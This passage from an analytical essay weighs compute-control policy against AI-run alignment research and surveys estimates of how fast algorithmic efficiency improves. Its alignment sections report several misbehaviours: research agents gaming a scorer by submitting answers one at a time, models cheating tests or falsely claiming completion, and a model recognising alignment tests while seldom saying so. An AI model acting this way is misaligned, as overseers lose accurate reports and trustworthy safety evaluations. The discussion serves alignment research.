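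This distinction explains how Pilz and colleagues can expect a lasting lead while Gundlach and colleagues expect convergence. It also makes it hard to use both arguments about the same danger. If an attacker keeps gaining from more capability, for instance by hitting more targets at once, compute and limits on it remain valuable. If the danger is a fixed capability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a lead in other respects doesn't prevent many developers from reaching it. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls can only delay access to such fixed capabilities.

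### How much one discovery costs

Gundlach and colleagues see the years of large advantage as a "governance window", when regulators can concentrate on a few developers and trusted organisations can work out safety procedures. A safeguard that will fade may still last through the years that matter, but its value depends on what governments and developers can do in that time and whether they do it.

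Compute control fades largely because many researchers keep finding efficiency gains. In the meek-models formula, if algorithms stopped improving but chips did not, the frontier developer's advantage would peak after about eight years instead of a little over three. Each researcher could say that their own contribution makes little difference, but together they would still bring the peak forward by years.

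A single research task, though, should be judged by how much it adds to the loss of compute control, and this varies enormously. At the threefold annual rate used earlier, publishing a 10% gain brings later capabilities forward by about a month, while a fivefold gain brings them forward by about a year and a half. If another laboratory would have published the same method six months later, publishing it now brings no capability forward by more than six months. The loss is much greater when nobody else was close to making the discovery, especially if a dangerous capability is already within reach of the largest developers.

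None of these researchers discusses which tasks a laboratory should give an AI system. Hooker writes about how to design thresholds, and Epoch AI about the demand for chips. Pilz and colleagues bring up research moratoria only for intolerably dangerous models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may have to regulate algorithms and research breakthroughs because limits on compute will stop working, so they see the decline of compute control as a reason to pay more attention to research. These arguments give a laboratory good grounds to accept a task whose likely by-product is a saving that is small or will soon be duplicated, but much weaker grounds to publish a large, general gain.

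## The case for AI-run research as a route to alignment

Barnett and Scher ask what the world would lose if training took little compute, and their critics dispute the size of that loss. The third view is that if alignment needs more work than people can do before dangerous AI arrives, and AI systems can do that work, then holding back AI-run research may be more dangerous than the weaker compute threshold it would cause.

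### Why human researchers may not be enough

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a capability loop, in which more capable AI speeds up capability research, and a safety loop, in which AI that people can use safely helps them make its successors safe faster. He fears that AI could drive the capability loop while the safety loop still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Those people would run out of time unless alignment turned out to be easy or somebody slowed capability research a great deal.

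Carlsmith's target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could build the MVP first and use its help with the rest, and people could still check the MVP's work.

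AI-run alignment research is linked to compute control mainly through how the AI is trained. Alignment is a young field, with few examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Ordinary AI research has far more of both, and much of the work is the same, such as writing code, debugging a training run or designing an experiment. A developer who wants an AI to be good at alignment research therefore has a reason to train it on ordinary AI research tasks. Making a model train faster is an obvious choice of task because the result is easy to score. Avoiding all efficiency tasks might produce a weaker alignment researcher, though it's unclear how much of the useful skill depends on them.

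Carlsmith doubts that the world will achieve a long global pause, but he doesn't conclude that compute control is unnecessary. He thinks restraint on capabilities remains extremely important because even an excellent alignment MVP needs time to work. An efficiency gain could leave it less time.

### Ten alignment failures

The best evidence that AI systems can do useful alignment work comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

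Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any score. A monitoring model checked the code, and the agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed:

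c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n), which rewards methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, but it would score zero if it closed none of the third gap. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

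The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). All ten improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Most also held up under Petri, an automated tool that draws out bad behaviour in longer conversations. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks through fine-tuning.

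For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each, and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because they could test and improve their ideas, while the people submitted theirs once and never saw a result. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which biases it upwards, and the geometric mean heavily penalises an untested idea that fails on a single benchmark. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues say they see the results as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison.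 People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine them.

A further trial used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial also favours the agent, which optimised directly for the Petri audit that scored it, whereas Anthropic's full training had to prepare the model for much more than these ten failures.

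### Weak-to-strong supervision

Alignment researchers also have to work out how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested agents on a small version of this problem, in which a weak model teaches a strong one. Their measure is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

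The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. As in the other study, the people had a narrower task, since the agents could invent new methods.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. One of the leading methods produced no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. They suspect they drew too little information from the model, but they tested only one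 idea.

The agents also cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted. Because they could submit answers as often as they liked, some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answers were correct. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. In the later study, Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded all 39.

Wen and colleagues conclude that alignment research is becoming short of good tests rather than ideas. Anthropic cautions that the result does not make current models "general-purpose alignment scientists". It chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem has a single objective score.

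### Research that is hard to check

Much of alignment research has no such score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and Buhl, of the UK's AI Security Institute, and their colleagues argue that automating this part could lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research never try to sabotage anything.

They are concerned about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A developer cannot release a very powerful model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models that they have deliberately misaligned, and then judge what the results imply for the real system. If human reviewers judge badly, training an AI on their approval will teach it to make the mistakes they miss. Some of its mistakes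 may also be unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

Errors can also arise when a developer combines sound results. Suppose the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals start at one to one, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the final odds are 1 to 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. If they all depend on one assumption and together count as only one paper, the probability is still about 33%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their weights and training data. The Anthropic study of ten failures has a mild version of this problem, because Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and checked them for cheating.

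Researchers in most sciences find this kind of mistake through later experiments, but in alignment they may find it only after a developer has deployed a misaligned model.

Bowkis and colleagues point to errors in current models as early evidence. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the claim that future errors will survive careful review is still a prediction.

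Carlsmith replies that alignment research varies in how hard it is to check. Some of it is conceptual, and people can assess it only by thinking about it, which has a poor record of producing agreement. But he thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have learned to evaluate quite well. AI systems could do a huge amount of this experimental work, including work on better ways to check conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest one such experiment, in which one team has an AI hide errors in papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

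Anthropic has a similar hope for weak-to-strong supervision. If agents discovered methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train AI systems to judge research whose results are harder to measure. The weak coding result and the failure to improve Sonnet 4 suggest that agents are not yet close to finding such methods. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods are enough. Dividing a hard judgement into easier ones helps, but somebody still has to combine the answers, and those answers may share the same error.

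I think the objection is stronger against plans to hand over the whole research programme than against using agents on measurable problems. A developer can let agents search for a treatment for sycophancy without letting them decide whether the next model is safe. Keeping that decision with people gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive, and people can get it wrong too.

### Whether automation speeds up capability work more

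Alignment research can speed up and still fall behind capability research. Suppose people would need five years to build a dangerous system and four years to learn how to align it. If AI makes capability research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, the dangerous system arrives in six months and the solution in 16, so the solution comes ten months after the system instead of a year before it.

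Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that this kind of imbalance is likely. An AI researcher can test new code or a mathematical answer and use the result to improve. Honesty and a lack of interest in power are much harder to define and score. Alignment also involves conceptual questions that capability research can mostly avoid, such as what a model should do when the people it serves give it conflicting instructions.

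A model may also recognise an alignment test and behave better because of it. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which measurements inside the model detected awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, while the model mentioned it in only about 1%. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this by rejecting any method that increased such awareness, but that safeguard depends on how well they can detect it.

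*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities because of "unsafe to verify" tasks* gives a further reason for the imbalance: the most direct way to learn whether something works is to try it and observe the outcome, but some alignment questions are too dangerous to settle that way.

Lermen doesn't measure the speed-up on either side. He also accepts that some parts of alignment have benchmarks, and the ten failures show that agents can make quick progress on them. Carlsmith adds that capability research also includes work that is hard to check, so evaluation problems should slow it down too. Companies that want to automate other kinds of work will have commercial reasons to solve those problems, but he worries that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

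Chen and colleagues concede part of Lermen's point. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about half an hour to train. More serious failures may appear only when a model works independently for days, and observing them reliably could take many long runs. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

Even if AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research, that is a poor reason to keep it out of alignment research. A laboratory that refused to use AI for alignment would not stop other developers from automating capability research, so alignment could fall further behind. A better response is to devote more AI labour to alignment and to be wary of tasks whose results speed up both kinds of research.

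### The older dispute over capability research

Long before AI systems could run these experiments, researchers were arguing about whether capability progress helps alignment. In *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), Kaj Sotala suggested that people cannot align advanced AI until they understand how it works. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, could not have studied modern language models before somebody built them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, produced confident nonsense when it lacked the answer, which gave researchers a concrete example of something like deception.

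Sotala also thought that early capability research could make the transition more gradual. If researchers waited until computers were much more powerful, progress might come in a sudden burst, leaving little time to learn from each new system.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, replied that some safety work has to wait until people have powerful AI, but that this is no reason to hurry. That period will come anyway, he argued, and bringing it forward by several years would be like having every alignment researcher hibernate for those years and then go back to work. He considered Sotala's argument about a gradual transition more sensible but still disagreed, because it depends on guessing which obstacles will hold up AI progress. He thought existing hardware was probably already sufficient.

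He also argued that adding people cannot speed up some kinds of work, since new concepts take years to develop and a field takes longer still to accept them. For the conceptual work, he cited Nate Soares of MIRI, who objects to research that advances alignment and capability together. If one line of thought needs 20 years and advanced AI is 21 years away, a discovery that brings AI forward by two years leaves too little time, even if it also makes many useful experiments possible.

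AI labour weakens this argument somewhat, because AI systems can work faster than people as well as in greater numbers. They might reduce the time it takes to work through a chain of ideas, which a larger human team could not do. But neither Anthropic study tested AI systems on work of that kind, and faster thinking would not remove the need to run long experiments or persuade other people.

A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay gives another reason to start early. If AI systems could do research while only three companies had the best models, and one of those companies concentrated on safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment. Two years later, eight companies might have the best models, and the share might be an eighth. These are rough guesses, and the commenter lists several assumptions behind them, including that AI systems can do useful alignment research before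 they become dangerous.

Neither argument for early progress applies well to efficiency discoveries. The performance effect makes the transition less gradual, and once a method spreads, the access effect lets more companies build powerful models. The discoveries may also teach researchers little about how those models work. They help alignment mainly by making some experiments cheaper.

### How large the alignment benefit is

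The benefit is clearest in the cost of labour. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips that train the models, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. This makes a much wider search affordable for problems with good benchmarks.

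It is far harder to say how much this reduces the risk from advanced AI. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The trial on Opus 4.8 came close to an alignment score that Anthropic had already achieved, so it suggests that AI-run research could save effort and data, not that it can solve problems people have been unable to solve. The weak-to-strong agents did tackle an open problem, but their success has not yet carried over to a production model.

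These experiments also needed very little training compute. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 1,600 half-hour training runs add up to roughly 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. This excludes the compute used to run Claude itself, but it suggests that more efficient training would have added little to this kind of research. The alignment case for tolerating efficiency gains therefore depends on those gains making larger experiments affordable, or on AI systems learning skills from efficiency tasks that they then apply to alignment. The two studies don't measure how much either effect would help alignment research.

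## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How much a single efficiency discovery matters depends partly on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is already falling. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. At the lower rate, a hundredfold drop takes just over four years, and at the higher rate about 13 months.

Measuring how fast the required compute falls directly would mean training a model with 2020 methods on a 2026 budget, and no company spends that much on outdated methods. Researchers instead estimate the rate by comparing models that developers trained for other reasons. Their estimates differ because they measure capability in different ways, and because some include the gains later developers get from learning from earlier models, while others try to exclude them.

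In an early measurement from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That is a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such a figure depends on the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms seem to matter little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything. The same problem affects the estimates for language models.

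### Fitting a scaling law to published models

The threefold figure comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They fitted the formula described earlier to data on 103 transformers and 127 other language models, mostly recurrent networks. This gave a halving time of eight months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year.

The estimate is much less certain than its popularity suggests. A later calculation with updated data gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The range is wide partly because developers were using more compute and better methods at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

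The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given moment, though some clearly have better ones than others. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

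### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Prediction error is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted

score = σ(s(A − H))

where A is the model's ability, H is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that did. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

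The next step relates ability to training compute C:

A = k ln C + q

Here k is how much extra compute raises ability, and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of exp(Δq / k).

Finding k required models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain was exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

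Small changes in k greatly affect the estimate because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The estimate is fourfold with Llama 2 alone and twentyfold with Llama 3.1 alone. Compute seems to have increased ability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the general improvement to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

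The central estimate rose to ninefold when the researchers followed the models with the best algorithms for their time rather than the most capable ones. For both estimates, they assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, but they had too little data to test it.

### Finding the cheapest model that catches up

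In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured catch-up progress without using the formula for k. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some developer has already reached. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

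The procedure is simple. Take a score on the index, such as 30, and find the first model to reach it. Then find each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Plot the logarithm of their training compute against their release dates and draw the best-fitting line. The slope gives the yearly fall for that score. Scher repeated this at intervals of five points for models released between 2023 and 2025. Some of his results were:

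| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median of all twelve lines is 16-fold. The sixtyfold figure in the title is a weighted average of the slopes, rounded from 57-fold, with weights that Scher chose. Leaving out the line for a score of 45 lowers the average to about 25-fold.

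That line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less. Scher agrees that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. A reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 were driving his results, so Scher removed both and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary widely.

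Several other features of the method probably make progress look too fast. It selects the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Mistaken entries in the database produced a rate of around 200-fold until Scher corrected them. Developers of newer models may also have tuned them to the benchmarks or accidentally trained them on the questions. The index also gives weight to skills such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023.

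Higher running costs can also offset part of a saving in training compute. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴). But the newer model reasons at length before answering. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, and by Scher's estimate it cost around $38 to test instead of $3.40. He doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, since running a model is usually cheap compared with what a malicious group could spend. The reader disagreed, at least for the more demanding tasks that models are only beginning to manage.

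Scher's estimate is lower than the one in his title. Taking the other literature into account, he expects catch-up progress of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. To make this testable, he predicted that the least compute needed for a model to score 65 would fall 20-fold by September 2026, from the estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed a year earlier. His critic, who disagreed more with his method than with the likely result, predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

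### Why catching up is easier than leading

A developer that is catching up can learn from the models ahead of it. One way is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's measured performance with about 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold efficiency gain depended on someone first training the original model, and figures for DistilBERT's training compute normally leave out the compute used to do that.

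Suppose the best model in the world took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A second developer might match it with 10²⁴ FLOP by distilling from it. But the first developer cannot use distillation to turn another 10²⁵ FLOP into a model that would otherwise need 10²⁶, because there is no model that capable to distill from. Multiplying physical compute by a catch-up rate would therefore overstate how fast the frontier advances.

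The follower also benefits from knowing that the capability is achievable, and it may know roughly how to achieve it. It can use a stronger model to write training examples or help with the engineering, and it can train on better public data than the first developer had.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Scher thinks excluding them is a mistake when measuring how fast a capability spreads, because later developers will use whatever models already exist. He is right about that, but his rate describes what happens after somebody has trained a capable model that others can learn from. If governments prevented anyone from training the first such model, a developer working in secret would have no model at that level to learn from and would probably progress more slowly.

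Estimates of catch-up progress vary widely, so it is not simply the larger of two measures. In an appendix to their paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues used almost the same direct method as Scher and got a central estimate of about tenfold a year, with individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold. Scher's figure is higher partly because he used a different index and different models.

### Estimates from 2026

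More recent work asks where the efficiency gains come from as well as how fast they arrive. In the newsletter mentioned earlier, Ho's best guess is that efficiency rises tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He admits that the guess might change from day to day. There is too little public data on post-training compute to measure a trend there. One case he considers implies a slower gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a general-knowledge test.

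Three estimates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) seem to agree closely: the eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and a threefold rate from a study of AI prices. But the price study measures the falling cost of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it could match the training figure by coincidence.

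Ho also wonders whether better algorithms can explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. One possible explanation is better training data, which all of these estimation methods count as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages. Now they filter heavily, mix sources carefully and use text written by other models.

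In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, six years of better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

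Combining the two kinds of improvement gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, with an error range from 1.49 to 1.65. Over six years that is about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give. The improvements seem to have overlapped, although measurement error may account for some of the shortfall.

Patel and Han say their rate is below the usual threefold partly because their experiment could not capture improvements that help only in larger runs or with longer texts. It also left out post-training, synthetic data and better tokenization. On the other hand, better data may help small models more than large ones, because a large model has enough capacity to take in poor text and still learn from the useful parts.

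### Gains that depend on scale

Several of these researchers suspect that efficiency gains are compute-dependent, meaning that they are large only when the training run is large. If so, no single annual rate applies to every developer.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gains by retraining small versions of GPT-2, in two sizes, with one change at a time. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. It then compared how much compute the original and modified models needed to reach the same error. The table gives the efficiency gain from each change, and a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

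| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares some stored information to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some of the earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's internal values in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (record the relative positions of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
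| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two attention methods compute-dependent because they did harm at the smaller size but almost none at the larger. They call layer normalisation and rotary embeddings compute-independent because each helped at both sizes. They conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, since some improvements work even on modest machines.

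The experiment is too small to support much more than that. Neither attention method produced a gain, so the claim that they help at larger scales rests on other evidence. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model faster to run, which is a different benefit. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes also fell by almost half as the model grew. Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. At the larger size, sparse attention finished with a lower error than the unmodified model, yet its result is below 1.

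Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's efficiency gain at 20- to 50-fold from translation results in the original 2017 paper, without retesting the transformer themselves. In that paper, for example, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a rival system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, provides a stronger test of the transformer. It treats a method's efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. The new method needs C / f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. If f(C) is the same for every C, small and large developers benefit equally.

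The transformer's advantage over earlier networks grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for an early transformer. Dividing compute better between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the other changes they considered multiply it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

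The total gain is much smaller at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues find a gain of about 76-fold over the same period, even after adding estimates from other studies for better data, tokenisation and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each token). That is around 1.5-fold a year, close to what Patel and Han found with newer recipes and a different test.

Scale also makes annual rates harder to interpret. The compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If a new method's advantage grows with compute, measured progress continues as developers build larger models, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers keep enlarging the same kind of transformer. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.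 Someone who extrapolates the 63% figure would expect rapid progress from algorithms, even though all of the measured progress comes from using more chips.

The weak point of the 2023 figure is that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A different slope for the LSTM would change the result considerably, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the general pattern is more convincing than the total.

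Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts it explains everything. He notes that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data are a more likely cause. The study by Gundlach and colleagues also ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason by trial and error.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of progress with limited hardware. US export controls restricted the chips its developer could buy. According to DeepSeek, the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a slightly worse version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta used about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, and Sanderson and colleagues judge that DeepSeek's model performed at least as well.

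Converting this gain into an annual rate would be a mistake. The two models came out about five months apart, so an elevenfold gain would imply progress of more than 300-fold a year. More likely, Meta's training was less efficient than it could have been, even in July 2024. The chip-hours also exclude earlier research and failed experiments, so they are a poor measure of the compute needed to develop the methods. Some people have questioned whether DeepSeek's numbers are reliable.

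DeepSeek saved compute with a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that the most important of these work best at large scale. He also worked on the Sanderson study, which put the gain from mixture of experts at seven- to elevenfold and classed it as compute-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues, however, use a constant twofold gain for the same design.

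DeepSeek was also not a small developer. If an H800 sustains the speed assumed earlier for an H100, training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 2,000 chips could finish that in about two months, whereas 100 chips would take more than three years. DeepSeek-V3 therefore shows that a company with thousands of chips can come close to developers with many more, but not that a group with a hundred chips can. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

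### Which rate applies to whom

I think 1.5-fold a year is the best-supported figure for a developer that works alone, on a small budget, with published methods and data. Two quite different experiments point to it, but both used far less compute than any model that worries governments, and neither included improvements in post-training. The true rate for such a developer could easily be somewhat higher.

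A developer with around 10²⁴ FLOP is small compared with the leading companies, but it has about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest run in either experiment, so it can use many of the methods that fail to help at smaller scales. If it has no stronger models to learn from, a two- to threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed seems reasonable before post-training, which would add to the reduction. If it can learn from a stronger model, catch-up rates of 10- to 20-fold a year are plausible, at least for skills that benchmarks measure well. Sixtyfold looks too high as a typical rate because it depends heavily on a few lines with steep slopes.

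Estimates of about three- to tenfold are more relevant to the largest developers. These developers can't rely on learning from a stronger model, but they can use compute-dependent methods at full scale and test new ones at the scale where they help. They also have improvements that outsiders never see. Amodei says that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and very occasionally tenfold. Some of the measured progress at this level comes from growing budgets, so it would probably slow if those budgets stopped growing.

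The compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached may fall fast at first and more slowly later, because of compute-dependent improvements, which help more in larger runs. If the old method needed an enormous run, one such improvement may cut the requirement sharply, but the next then applies to a much smaller run, where it helps less. This is an inference from the LSTM and transformer results, and general improvements or better data could keep the fall going.

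The most useful new measurement would be a larger version of the experiments by Patel and Han and by Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers could train models on each combination of recipe and data from several years, at compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. They could then repeat some of the runs with training examples from a stronger model, counting the compute used to produce those examples separately. The first set would show how the gain changes with scale, and the repeats would show how much of catch-up progress depends on learning from a stronger model. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours, or three days on 100 H100s. A government or a large AI company could easily afford a full set, though it would be expensive for a university.

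To measure the effect of post-training, developers would have to report how much compute they used after the main training run, how much the model used on each test, and whether they trained it on another model's outputs. Researchers should also run old and new models on the same tests. The index that Scher used changes its mix of benchmarks over time, so a score of 65 on a later version may not represent the same capability as it did when he made his forecast.

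## What AI systems have contributed to efficiency so far

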